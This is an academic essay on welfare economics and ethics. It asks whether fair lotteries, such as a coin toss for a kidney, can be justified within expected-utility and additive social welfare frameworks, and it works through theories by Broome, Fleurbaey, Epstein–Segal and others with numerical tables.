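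Lotteries also guard against partiality, which is a separate reason to use them. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat without drawing lots. The judge at his trial thought that they should have drawn lots, partly to put people with equal rights on an equal footing and partly to prevent partiality. Anyone who cares about results can value the second reason, since biased officials tend to produce bad results. I will therefore assume that the hospital is unbiased and would pick Ann only because somebody has to get the kidney.

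### Why the expected values are equal

Let F be any rule that gives each final distribution a number. If F is impartial, F(80, 20) and F(20, 80) are the same number, which we can call K. Giving the kidney to Ann leads to (80, 20) whichever way a coin would have landed, so

value of giving it to Ann = ½F(80, 20) + ½F(80, 20) = ½K + ½K = K

value of the toss = ½F(80, 20) + ½F(20, 80) = ½K + ½K = K.

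Nothing here depends on what F is, apart from its impartiality:

| Rule for outcomes | Heads: (80, 20) | Tails: (20, 80) | Kidney to Ann | Toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of square roots | 13.42 | 13.42 | 13.42 | 13.42 |
| Total minus a quarter of the gap | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Lower level counted twice | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Lowest level only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

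Even a lottery that gave Ann a 99% chance would have the same score as a fair one.

The problem comes from giving each state of the world its own value and then averaging, not from adding across people. The last three rules in the table are not additive, yet they rank the toss and giving the kidney to Ann equally, as the first two do. Ex ante prioritarianism, which is additive across people, ranks the toss higher because √50 + √50 is 14.14. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that other ways of combining the states have the same problem. If a rule values each outcome regardless of its probability, it assigns K on heads and K on tails, so by state dominance the toss is exactly as good as giving the kidney to Ann.

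Averaging over states also limits what we can say about equal risks of death. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, describes a result by Ralph Keeney, which we can illustrate with two people:

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person is certain to die | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each has a separate ½ risk | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Both share a single ½ risk | ½ | 0 | ½ |

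The middle row, with separate, equal risks, is the average of the other two, so its expected value lies halfway between theirs. If we prefer separate, equal risks to the certain death of one person, we must prefer the shared risk to both. But many people also want to avoid catastrophes, and would rather have one certain death than an even chance of two. If a score depends only on the number of deaths, its expected value cannot fit both preferences.

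### Rules that depend on people's chances

Harsanyi's theorem requires the overall ranking of prospects to satisfy independence. If giving the kidney to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, independence implies that any lottery between them is equally good too. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep independence for each person's own ranking but drop it for the overall ranking. They replace it with two conditions on prospects that are equally good overall:

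- *Mixture symmetry*: a lottery that gives the two prospects chances of ⅓ and ⅔ is as good as one that gives them ⅔ and ⅓, and likewise for other chances.
- *Randomization preference*: if one person would do better under the first prospect and another under the second, a fair coin toss between them is better than either.

Together with continuity and the Pareto principle for prospects, these conditions imply that we can represent the overall ranking by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people with expected levels m₁ and m₂, a simple impartial version is

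W = λ(m₁² + m₂²) + 2m₁m₂, with λ at least 0 and less than 1.

With λ = ½, the kidney case works out as follows:

| Ann's chance of the kidney | Expected levels | W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (80, 20) | 6,600 |
| ⅔ | (60, 40) | 7,400 |
| ½ | (50, 50) | 7,500 |
| ⅓ | (40, 60) | 7,400 |

If λ were 1, W would be the square of the total and every row would score 10,000, as it would for a utilitarian. With λ = ½, W is three times the squared mean, minus the variance. The variance is across what each person can *expect*, so subtracting it penalizes unequal prospects.

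Many other functions would favour the toss. Epstein and Segal say that any strictly quasi-concave function of expected utilities, roughly one that favours mixtures, expresses a concern for fair chances. Mixture symmetry narrows the choice to quadratic functions. It adds little in the kidney case, where any impartial rule would treat the second and fourth rows alike, but it also applies to prospects that are equally good without being mirror images. Someone could want fair chances for Ann and Ben without having a firm view about such prospects.

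Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, start instead from the veil of ignorance. Their observer has a chance zᵢ of being person i, and scores a policy by

z₁φ₁(U₁) + z₂φ₂(U₂) + … + z_Nφ_N(U_N),

where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility and each φᵢ is an increasing function. If φ is the square root for everyone and the observer is equally likely to be Ann or Ben, giving the kidney to Ann scores ½√80 + ½√20 = 6.71 and the toss scores √50 = 7.07. The functions can also differ between people, which lets the observer take account of the fact that some people are more comfortable with risk than others.

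Harsanyi would object that the observer has one chance in two of ending up with the kidney under either policy, since even if it goes to Ann, the observer might turn out to be Ann. Grant and colleagues call such imaginary risks *accidents of birth*, and distinguish them from the *life chances* that people really face. They apply independence to each kind separately, and prove that the φ functions are concave exactly when the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth. If the observer is indifferent between them, the rule becomes Harsanyi's utilitarianism. The preference for life chances seems reasonable, because nobody in the hospital faces the observer's lottery, and Ben has a chance of getting the kidney only if the coin is tossed.

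### Fair chances and equal results

All these functions depend only on what each person can expect, so they ignore how unequal the results will be. In *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011) credit this objection to Fleurbaey and accept that it applies to their earlier rule. Suppose the hospital could offer a compromise treatment that puts both patients at 50 for certain. The toss also gives each patient an expected value of 50, so the rule ranks the two options equally, although the toss is sure to leave one patient at 20.

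*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) shows that a rule must violate independence if it favours the toss over giving the kidney to Ann, and the compromise over the toss. The paper considers one person's preferences about how much money that person and somebody else receive. Suppose Ann would rather have 8 for herself and 5 for Ben than 7 each. Now suppose her choice takes effect only if a coin lands tails, and that on heads she gets 1,000 and Ben gets nothing. She might now choose 7 each on tails, to make up for Ben's poor prospects on heads. Independence forbids this switch, because what happens on heads is the same whichever she chooses.

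Their other main result concerns inequality in results. Suppose that:

- Ann would rather that she and Ben win or lose together than that one wins and the other loses;
- if she prefers one lottery for herself to another, she does so whatever Ben's lottery is;
- it does not matter to her which side of the coin leads to which result.

These assumptions contradict each other. If Ben wins on heads, Ann must prefer winning on heads to winning on tails, because then they win together. By the second assumption, she must still prefer winning on heads when Ben wins on tails, but then exactly one of them wins and their results are unequal. So a concern for equal results must affect each person's attitude to their own risks, and no function of expected utilities alone can express it.

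A mixed score avoids the contradiction by giving up the second assumption. It takes a weighted average of the expected value of the outcomes and the value of the expected levels. With equal weights, and equally distributed equivalents based on the square root, it gives:

| Score | Kidney to Ann | Toss | 50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the equivalent | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Equivalent of the expected levels | 45 | 50 | 50 |
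| Average of the two | 45 | 47.5 | 50 |

Only the average ranks the three options in the order most people seem to want. But like Parfit's mixed principle, it can violate both state dominance and ex ante Pareto.

### What half a chance is worth

So far we have assumed that half a chance of the kidney is worth half as much to a patient as the kidney itself. Bradley and Stefánsson drop this assumption. If the kidney adds 60 to Ann's good and half a chance of it adds 40, the coin toss gives her and Ben a value of 60 each. The total is 120, compared with 100 if the kidney goes to Ann, so even someone who only adds up what prospects are worth to people should toss the coin.

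Whether the toss ranks higher depends a good deal on how people's attitudes to risk depart from expected utility. On Buchak's theory, with the cautious risk function r(p) = p², a one-half chance of rising from 20 to 80 is worth only 20 + 60 × ¼ = 35. The toss then has a total value of 70, which is less than the total for giving the kidney to Ann outright. A strong enough priority weighting can reverse this ranking, as γ = 2 does in the Atkinson family, though γ = 1 does not. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that theories like Buchak's can support the toss only if the planner's dislike of inequality stands in the right relation to people's dislike of risk, and it seems odd for fairness to depend on that.

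One view treats chances as goods in their own right, with diminishing marginal value. An extra 10% chance is then worth more to someone with no chance than to someone who already has 80%. This explains the toss neatly, but it is a strong claim about what is good for a person. It implies that Ben gains something from a toss he loses, even if he never hears of it.

Borah (2019), in *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi’s Impartial Observer*, relies instead on people's own concern for fairness. A patient who would rather get the kidney than have it go to another patient might still prefer a lottery that gives him a 90% chance and the other patient a 10% chance over getting it for certain. Borah shows how to include such preferences in a utilitarian sum. But this approach gives us no reason to toss the coin if Ann and Ben are both selfish, and Diamond's case seems just as strong when they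 are.

### Why not toss again?

Suppose the hospital tosses the coin and Ann wins. As we saw with ex ante prioritarianism, a rule that favours the toss will favour another one if we reapply it after each result, so the hospital will never operate.

The best-known answer comes from Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. As Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) retell it in *When Fair Isn’t Fair*, a mother has one treat that she cannot divide between her two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. Abby wins the toss, but her brother points out that, by their mother's own preferences, tossing again would be better than giving Abby the treat. The mother replies that he has had his chance.

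Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that a plan to toss again whenever Abby wins would give her brother an overall chance of ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾ and leave Abby with ¼. The second toss looks fair only if one ignores the first. Another argument against a second toss, which they credit to Ittay Nissan-Rozen, is that the winner of the first owns the treat, so the loser no longer has a claim to it.

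Epstein and Segal make the mother's answer precise by valuing each remaining option together with what might have happened. Suppose Ann has won the toss in the kidney case, with λ = ½. If the hospital keeps to the result, the expected levels as seen from the start are (50, 50), which score 7,500. If it tosses the coin again, they are (35, 65), which score 7,275.

A rule of this kind can have harsh effects. In another of their examples, two people have to share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3. The objective is the product of the two expected utilities, and the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. After the toss the winner will be at 12 and the loser at 2. If we apply the product afresh, we should now give both units of money to the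 loser, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. To keep to the plan, we have to add to each person's utility what they would have had if the coin had landed the other way:

| | Winner | Loser | Product afresh | Product with past chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of money each | 12 | 2 | 24 | (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196 |
| All the money to the loser | 10 | 3 | 30 | (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180 |

So the loser gets no money because they could have won the health benefit. This reason against compensation is much less convincing than the reason against a second toss. A second toss would only replace one loser with another, whereas the money would go to somebody who is badly off.

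If past chances count, we also need to know how far back to look. Harsanyi asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the biological lottery that decides who is born with which advantages. Epstein and Segal answer that the biological lottery can make another one unnecessary. They see no reason to reshuffle people's genes at random, for instance, because everyone has already had an equal chance of the best ones. But suppose the army must draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour. If a rule that green-eyed people go first was in place before they were born, the biological lottery has already decided between them. Epstein and Segal's theory favours a new lottery only if the two people still have equal claims, but they leave open when the counting of chances starts. This is a large gap, because if we start counting before birth, we could tell anyone born with a serious illness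 that they have already had their chance of being born healthy.

### Fleurbaey's case for looking only at results

Fleurbaey denies that the toss is better at all. His argument starts with a machine that selects the winner and has the winner's name written on it. If the name is Ann, using the machine is the same as giving the kidney to Ann. If the name is Ben, an impartial judge should think the result just as good. Since the judge thinks the machine equally good whichever name it bears, hiding the name should make no difference. A coin is a machine of this kind, because exactly how someone tosses it determines how it lands, even though we cannot tell which way that will be. On this view Ann and Ben do not both have a real chance, so one has false hopes and the other has false fears. Fleurbaey adds that a truly random device would make no practical difference, since we would still know that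 exactly one of them was going to lose.

The argument raises a difficulty for anyone who treats chances as goods. Bradley and Stefánsson mean objective chances by this, and if the result of the coin toss is already fixed, it is unclear what good the loser received.

But we can also ask how the name got onto the machine. Fleurbaey concedes that the toss would be better if Ann had been picked because she was the niece of the king's butler, so he supposes that an earlier coin toss picked her. In that case Ben has already had his chance, and Machina's mother would agree that he doesn't need another. With that stipulation, the example does not show that fair chances are worthless.

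Fleurbaey does not want to dismiss such a widespread concern as an illusion, and suggests two ways to account for it. One is to count hope as part of how well a life goes. If the kidney simply goes to Ann, Ben has neither the kidney nor any hope of it, while the loser of a coin toss has at least had some hope. On this view, a later toss is better because the hope lasts longer, and a secret toss has no value. The other way is to value random devices because they guarantee impartiality. Statisticians can reasonably pick people for a survey by their date of birth, but hardly anyone would accept this method for handing out valuable prizes unless someone had first drawn the dates at random. Both suggestions keep the expected value and change what counts as part of an outcome.

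### What people choose

Experiments can show whether people care about chances, but not whether they should. Borah cites work by Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2013) and by Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010) on the *probabilistic dictator game*. One player has a sum of money and cannot share it, but can give another player any chance of receiving the whole amount. Many players gave some chance away, and the average was about 10%. The expected value of outcomes cannot explain this as a strict preference, because if a player thinks it better to keep the money than to let the other have it, any increase in the other's chance lowers the expected value. So people do care about chances, but when their own money is at stake, they care far too little to make the chances equal.

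Andreoni and colleagues removed self-interest from the choice. Their 702 participants, at a university in California, divided lottery tickets between pairs of poor Kenyan families, and the family with the winning ticket received $10. A computer had already assigned ten of the twenty tickets, often very unequally, and the participant assigned the other ten. Some participants assigned their tickets before the draw, and others did so after learning that the winning ticket was one of their ten, but not which one.

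Most choices made before the draw gave the two families ten tickets each overall, while the most common choice after it was to split the participant's own tickets five and five. The share of choices that equalised the overall totals was 34 percentage points lower in a group of 72 people who chose after the draw than in a group of 71 who chose before it, and the share that split the participant's own tickets evenly was 35 points higher.

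The same people also switched when they had chosen before the draw and were unexpectedly allowed to revise their choice. The most common pattern was to equalise the totals at first and then split the remaining tickets evenly. Suppose the computer gave all its tickets to family A, and the participant gave all ten of theirs to family B. If the participant makes the mistake that Machina's mother avoids, and splits those ten evenly after learning that one of them has won, A's overall chance is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

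Participants did not seem to regard switching as a mistake. Someone who wanted equal overall chances and knew they would be tempted to switch should want to commit in advance. About 40% strictly preferred to commit and about 30% preferred to stay flexible, but the people most likely to switch tended to prefer flexibility. Many participants who had to write down a full plan before the draw asked for an even split if one of their tickets won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people most commonly follow a simple rule of treating others equally in whatever decision they now face, without working out the overall chances. If so, most people's preference for fair lotteries is not the consistent one that Epstein and Segal describe. Most participants had strict preferences, so they were not maximising the expected value of an impartial score either.

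One family always received the whole $10, however, so these participants could choose only between two ways of equalising chances, not between equal chances and equal results. Cappelen and colleagues studied results more directly in *Just Luck* (2013). According to Andreoni and colleagues, they found that people are especially unwilling to accept unequal results that come from luck rather than choice. This suggests that most people still object to inequality produced by a fair draw. But a kidney, unlike money, cannot be shared out after a draw, so someone who would split the winnings from a gamble may still want a hospital to toss a coin to decide who gets the kidney.

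## Writing fairness into the description of outcomes

The scores that fail to favour the coin toss all rest on the assumption that Ben ends up in the same position whether he loses a fair draw or never has one. Broome rejects this assumption in *Weighing Goods*. On his view, "Ben gets nothing after a fair draw" and "Ben gets nothing without a draw" are different outcomes, and the second is worse because unfairness harms the person who suffers it. Bradley and Stefánsson, describing this reply to Diamond, point out that we already distinguish between getting something honestly and getting it dishonestly.

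### The cost of being passed over

Write h for the harm to a patient whom the hospital passes over without a draw. (This h has nothing to do with the function h that described personal caution.) The kidney case then looks like this:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney to Ann | 80 + (20 − h) | 80 + (20 − h) | 100 − h |
| Toss | 80 + 20 | 20 + 80 | 100 |

The toss is better by h however the coin lands, so preferring it no longer violates state dominance. The change works for other rules too. If h is 4, the sum of square roots is 13.42 for the toss and 12.94 for giving the kidney to Ann. The size of h matters only when being fair reduces well-being. If organising the toss delayed the operation and left the winner 5 units worse off, someone who adds up well-being should toss the coin only if h is more than 5.

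Broome thinks a draw is only partly fair, because one patient still ends up with nothing. So we can assign the loser of a draw a harm f between 0 and h. A compromise treatment that puts both patients at 50 then scores 100, the toss scores 100 − f, and giving the kidney to Ann scores 100 − h. Averaging ex ante and ex post scores gave the same order, but this expected sum also satisfies state dominance and ex ante Pareto, and it does not favour tossing again after Ann wins.

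All this depends on what h measures. If it measures hurt feelings, h is zero when the favouritism stays secret. Broome must hold that Ben's life goes worse even if he never learns that there was a kidney, which nobody who locates well-being entirely in experience can accept. We could instead count the unfairness against the outcome without assigning it to anyone's well-being. But then two outcomes could differ in value even though each person is equally well off in both, which violates Pareto indifference and removes a premise of Harsanyi's theorem.

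### How finely may we split outcomes?

If we can always add detail to an outcome, it may seem that no preference could count against expected utility theory. Broome raises this worry himself with the example of Maurice, which Mamou (2018) examines in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences form a cycle, so they seem to violate transitivity. But Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, and not when it is Rome. If staying at home is a different outcome in each case, his preferences no longer form a cycle.

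The same trick would remove any circle of preferences, so transitivity would rule out nothing. Broome calls this the emptiness problem and suggests two ways to avoid it. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction between outcomes but require people to be indifferent between them unless they differ in such a way.

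Either limit rules out silly cases. Someone who wants Ann to get the kidney on weekdays and Ben to get it at weekends can't defend this by splitting outcomes by day, because the day gives no reason to care who gets the kidney. A fair draw arguably does give such a reason. But Broome's limit only helps once we have settled what it is rational to care about. Fleurbaey, who thinks that an unpredictable machine adds nothing of value, could accept the limit and conclude that losing a draw and being passed over are not different outcomes. The split therefore shows that a preference for the toss is consistent with maximising an expected sum, but gives no independent reason for it.

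Some philosophers want a weaker limit. James Dreier, as Mamou reports, would let Maurice keep his preferences as long as he really cares about how staying at home relates to the alternative. This limit would also allow the preferences of someone who really cares about weekdays. The philosopher Schwarz sees no problem with the theory fitting any behaviour at all, since we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way. This view is reasonable for a theory that describes how choices fit an agent's goals, but it is harder to accept for Harsanyi's argument, which depends on the axioms restricting how a planner may rank prospects.

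### Prospects that could not exist

Splitting outcomes creates a more technical problem, because the standard versions of expected utility theory assume that we can combine outcomes with probabilities however we like. If "Ben loses a fair draw" is an outcome, there must be a prospect that leads to it for certain, but a draw that Ben is certain to lose isn't fair.

We can make some sense of such prospects by looking back. The day after a fair draw, it may be certain that Ben lost, while someone who has only heard a rumour may be 90% sure. These are possible states of information about a past draw, but they are not options the hospital can choose before the draw.

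This matters because Harsanyi's argument for adding across people assumed that every combination of utilities was possible. No procedure could produce a prospect that gives (80, 20 − h) on heads and (20, 80) on tails, because the 20 − h means that Ben never had a chance and the 20 means that Ann lost a fair draw. Putting fairness into the outcomes protects the sum from Diamond's example, but it also removes some of the comparisons Harsanyi used to derive the sum.

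One response is to change the underlying decision theory. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a version that assigns values to propositions, such as "the hospital tosses a coin and Ben loses", and does not require every outcome to be available at every probability. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) extends the axiomatic argument for utilitarianism to this theory. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Jeffrey's theory still cannot easily represent Diamond's preference, because it leaves out what *would* have happened, so they add these counterfactuals. A planner can then prefer the toss because Ben could have won, and still maximise value in Jeffrey's sense, though not expected utility in the standard sense.

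### Additive in more than form?

Even if the technical problem has a solution, the new score may not be additive in any interesting way. Ben gets no kidney and no chance of one whether the hospital gives the kidney to Ann or throws it away. Yet his level is 20 − h in the first case and 20 in the second. His term depends only on his own level, as the definition of an additive score requires, but his level now depends on how the hospital treats Ann.

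If we may freely write fairness into the description of outcomes, we can turn almost any score into a sum. For example, the rule that subtracts a quarter of the gap from the total gives (80, 20) a score of 85. If we count the 15 units subtracted as a harm to Ben, his true level is 5. The plain sum of 80 and 5 is also 85, so we have turned an egalitarian objective into a utilitarian one.

The example of Able, Baker and Rick shows what happens to separability. Subtracting a quarter of the sum of the gaps made Rick's level relevant to a choice that affected only the other two. Now charge a quarter of each gap to the worse-off person in the pair:

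| | Able | Baker | Rick | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x* before the charge | 50 | 100 | 10 | 160 |
| x* after the charge | 37.5 | 100 | −22.5 | 115 |
| y* before the charge | 54 | 90 | 10 | 154 |
| y* after the charge | 45 | 90 | −21 | 114 |

The sums after the charge rank x* above y*, as the inequality penalty did. The new score satisfies separability, but only because Rick is now affected, gaining 1.5 units when Baker's level falls closer to his. If inequality itself harms people in this way, almost every choice affects almost everyone, so separability rarely lets us ignore anyone.

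Broome's version is less permissive, because it counts something as unfair only if somebody has failed to treat a person's claim properly. Rick has no such complaint merely because Baker is better off. The sum is therefore additive in substance only if we can defend our account of unfairness without relying on the score we want.

### Valuing the chance itself

Bradley and Stefánsson agree with Broome that we have to describe outcomes carefully, but object that this leaves open how to redescribe them. They instead count chances as good for people, so that a toss gives Ben a good and not just the absence of a harm.

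They first ask when a planner who respects ex ante Pareto would prefer the toss. Let e be the equally distributed equivalent of giving the kidney to Ann. Let c be the level that, if certain, would be exactly as good for a patient as the toss. If c is the same for both patients, the toss is as good as both having c for certain, and giving Ann the kidney is as good as both having e. So the planner prefers the toss exactly when c is greater than e, that is, when the planner dislikes inequality more than the patients dislike risk.

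Here are some combinations for the kidney case. The middle column uses Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², and in the last column a chance p of the kidney is worth √p times as much as the kidney.

| Planner's rule | Patients neutral about risk (c = 50) | Cautious patients (c = 35) | Patients who value chances (c ≈ 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (e = 50) | Equal | Kidney to Ann | Toss |
| Square root (e = 45) | Toss | Kidney to Ann | Toss |
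| Logarithm (e = 40) | Toss | Kidney to Ann | Toss |
| γ = 2 (e = 32) | Toss | Toss | Toss |

When c and e are equal, the planner also satisfies state dominance, and the toss has no advantage. Prioritarians can keep Harsanyi's premises by making personal caution match the weighting function, but this makes c equal to e. They then cannot prefer a fair draw unless they also change the description of the outcomes.

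If the patients have different attitudes, the planner prefers the toss when e is below the lowest c, and prefers giving the kidney to Ann when e is above the highest c. When e is in between, the planner's preference depends on how the planner combines the patients' interests.

Buchak's veil of ignorance doesn't help, because a planner who doesn't know how the patients feel about risk would use the same degree of caution to value their prospects and to weigh inequality between them, so c equals e again. Psychologists and economists have also proposed a risk function that overweights small probabilities and underweights larger ones. A planner who maximised the total value of people's prospects, measured this way, might hold a draw among three patients but give something up to avoid a draw between two.

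In Bradley and Stefánsson's own theory, *chance-sensitive utility*, the value of an outcome can depend on the lottery that produced it:

value of lottery P = p₁V(z₁, P) + p₂V(z₂, P) + … + p_mV(z_m, P),

where z₁, …, z_m are the possible outcomes. They prove that if the patients value chances as in the last column, so that a chance is worth more than its proportional share of the good, any planner who does not positively favour inequality will prefer the toss.

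They also give an independent reason to think that people value chances in this way. The assumption that explains the fair draw also explains why most people would rather bet on an urn they know to be half red than on one whose mixture they do not know. Suppose a chance p is worth 60√p. A known half chance is then worth about 42, while an even gamble between a 10% chance and a 90% chance is worth only about 38.

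That pattern is evidence about what people prefer. Bradley and Stefánsson go further and claim that a chance is good for a person even if they lose, and whether or not they want it. They use "chance" broadly, for any probability that ought to guide a decision once we know it, so a coin can give Ben a chance even if how it will land is already physically determined. They add that if chances are goods of any kind, someone who cares about equality has a reason to equalise them, even if each extra bit of chance is worth as much as the last.

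The theory does not always favour equal chances. Suppose a chance p is worth 60√p to Ann and 60p^0.9 to Ben. The total value is about 74.6 for an even toss, but about 76.4 for a draw that gives Ann a 28% chance and Ben a 72% chance. Bradley and Stefánsson expect the larger chance to go to the person who is more comfortable with risk, but with these functions it goes to the other person. In both cases, a planner who maximises the total would have to bias the draw according to the patients' temperaments. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that planners rarely know enough to do this, and that doing it would reward people for becoming less cautious. These are good practical reasons for an even draw, but many people would say that Ann and Ben deserve equal chances simply because their claims are equal.

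### Claims in proportion to their strength

Broome's theory of fairness starts from that thought. A *claim* is a reason, owed to a person, for giving that person a good. Ben's need may give him a claim to the kidney. If operating on him would give a junior surgeon useful practice, that is a reason to choose him, but not one we owe to him. Claims can come from needs, rights or debts of gratitude, though Broome offers no complete list.

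Fairness requires "that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, stresses that this requirement is purely comparative. If Ann and Ben have equal claims and the hospital throws the kidney away, it treats them with perfect fairness. There is a separate requirement to satisfy claims, and it is usually strong enough to make waste wrong. In our example, throwing the kidney away leaves both patients at 20, for a total of 40, while the toss scores 100 − f, so waste would be better only if f were above 60. Piller thinks that fairness can outweigh the requirement to satisfy claims when less is at stake. For example, two children who want different outings may prefer to stay at home rather than draw lots and watch the other one win.

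The greater good can also override fairness when we must choose between saving more people and saving fewer. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that if we can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that we should simply save the five.

Several critics take Broome to mean that half a chance of a kidney is a substitute for the kidney, and object that it is not. Piller replies that they have misread the theory. A draw partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, but not Ben's claim. It is partly fair because it treats Ann and Ben equally in one respect, although it gives them unequal results. Broome's argument for lotteries therefore does not depend on chances being goods, and someone who finds chance-sensitive utility hard to believe can still accept the argument.

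When claims differ in strength, proportionality suggests a weighted lottery. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes the rule as

Ann's chance = (strength of Ann's claim) / (sum of the strengths of all the claims).

If Ann's claim is twice as strong as Ben's, she gets a ⅔ chance of the good. If the good can be divided, like grain, she gets ⅔ of it.

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that we cannot calculate the weights. Suppose Ann needs a medicine to save her life and somebody else needs it to save a finger. Ann's claim is clearly stronger, but nobody knows by how much. If the other person would lose an arm instead, their chance of getting the medicine should go up, but again nobody knows by how much. Since fairness cannot require the impossible, Kirkpatrick and Eastwood conclude that it does not require proportionality.

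Sharadin answers that the objection would apply equally to sharing out grain among people with unequal claims. We need the same numbers there, yet hardly anyone doubts that stronger claims deserve larger shares. Sometimes we need only the ratio between two claims, which may be obvious even when their absolute strengths are not. More generally, Sharadin distinguishes what fairness requires from the *background conditions* that let us comply. People rarely know exactly how confident they are in their beliefs, so they cannot follow the rules of probability exactly. This does not make the rules wrong, and we look for rough methods that come close to following them.

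Piller thinks the objection works only if there is a precise fact about the strength of claims that we can never discover, and sees no reason to believe that such an undiscoverable fact exists. We may be able to measure the strength of claims, for instance by using expected utility and comparing it across people. Or there may be no precise fact about how much worse it is to lose an arm than a finger. In that case, we could pick any number at random from a suitable range. Piller suggests a chance of between about 75% and 98% for the person who would lose the arm.

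Kirkpatrick and Eastwood also argue that Broome undermines the theory by ruling out the experts and rules that might supply the weights. Of the two defenders, Sharadin accepts that Broome cannot use either, but thinks any theory of fairness needs some account of the strength of claims. Piller denies that Broome rules out experts, since Broome only mentions that they may be biased.

The philosopher Brad Hooker raised the more serious worry that even a correctly weighted lottery might let someone die to save someone else's finger. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not favour a lottery in such a case. Weighted lotteries are fair procedures, but they risk an unfair result, and that risk has to be weighed against the unfairness of giving the weaker claimant no chance.

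A simple model, which is not Piller's, illustrates this. Suppose the claims have strengths s and 1 − s, where s is at least ½. Leaving a claim unsatisfied creates unfairness equal to its strength, and denying the weaker claimant any chance adds half the strength of that claim.

| Strengths of the claims | Unfairness of the weighted lottery: 2s(1 − s) | Unfairness of satisfying the stronger claim: 1.5(1 − s) |
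|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The lottery is fairer when the claims are nearly equal, and giving the good to the person with the stronger claim is fairer when that claim is much stronger. If being denied a chance mattered more, the lottery would remain fairer at larger differences between the claims. Piller's reading thus removes Hooker's counterexample, but it makes the theory less definite, because the theory has no rule for comparing the two kinds of unfairness.

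A purely comparative notion of fairness also leaves out some justified complaints. Piller imagines marking every student's essay by throwing dice. On Broome's theory this is perfectly fair, although all the students have reason to complain. Piller would call it unjust but not unfair. *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* reports that Hooker and others want a theory of fairness to include a non-comparative part as well. A score that counts only comparative unfairness would record no harm from unfairness to any of the students.

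### Fairness as a limit on acts

Broome says his discovery was that fairness requires proportionality and "not the maximization of anything". But if unfairness lowers the score of an outcome, maximizing the score involves keeping total unfairness down, whoever is responsible for it. Piller says that Broome in this way "consequentialises" fairness, by taking a principle about how to treat people and weighing it as one good among others. *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* argues that this cannot work, because consequentialism is forward-looking and incompatible with descriptions of outcomes that invoke fairness. A consequentialist could reply that "Ben lost a fair draw" is a fact about how the world turns out, even if part of it concerns the past.

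Parfit's deontic egalitarians, who object to how people bring a distribution about, have a different complaint. Suppose that you run the hospital that has to choose between Ann and Ben. Two other hospitals face the same choice, and their directors intend to give the kidneys to friends. They will hold fair draws instead if you give your kidney to Ann, whom they both want to help. Leaving f aside, the expected totals for the three hospitals are:

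- if you toss the coin: 300 − 2h;
- if you give the kidney to Ann: 300 − h.

The score tells you to pass Ben over. Increasing h to show how much fairness matters only makes the recommendation stronger.

On the deontic view, you owe Ben a fair draw even though other people will break their obligations. The patients at the other hospitals can complain too, but to their own directors. A defender of the score will answer that those two patients suffer exactly what Ben would suffer, and that anyone who cares about unfairness should want less of it. This reply has some force if unfairness is simply a harm that befalls people, but less if a claim is something one person owes another, as Broome's own definition suggests.

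A well-known reply on behalf of maximising is to give each agent a separate ranking, in which that agent's own unfair acts count for more. If your own unfairness subtracts 3h from the score and anyone else's subtracts h, tossing the coin scores 300 − 2h in your ranking and passing Ben over scores 300 − 3h. You should then toss the coin, and you are still choosing the outcome that ranks highest.

But this ranking is relative to you. Consider one of the other directors, whose own unfair acts also count three times:

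| | Your score | The other director's score |
|---|---|---|
| You toss the coin, the others favour friends | 300 − 2h | 300 − 4h |
| You favour Ann, the others toss coins | 300 − 3h | 300 − h |

The two of you now rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders. Neither of you is mistaken, so a single number can no longer measure how good an outcome is. Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single overall ranking, so it does not support a collection of rankings like these. A public body that wants all its officials to pursue the same objective cannot use such a collection.

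The factor of 3 is also a problem. If your unfair act would prevent four by other people, yours counts as 3h and theirs as 4h, so you should do it. No real number is large enough to represent the view that you may never treat Ben unfairly, however many unfair acts that would prevent. And if the two later unfair acts would be your own, they would count as 6h together, so your ranking still favours the single unfair act now, at 3h. The ranking can rule this out only if it is relative to the time of choice as well as to the agent.

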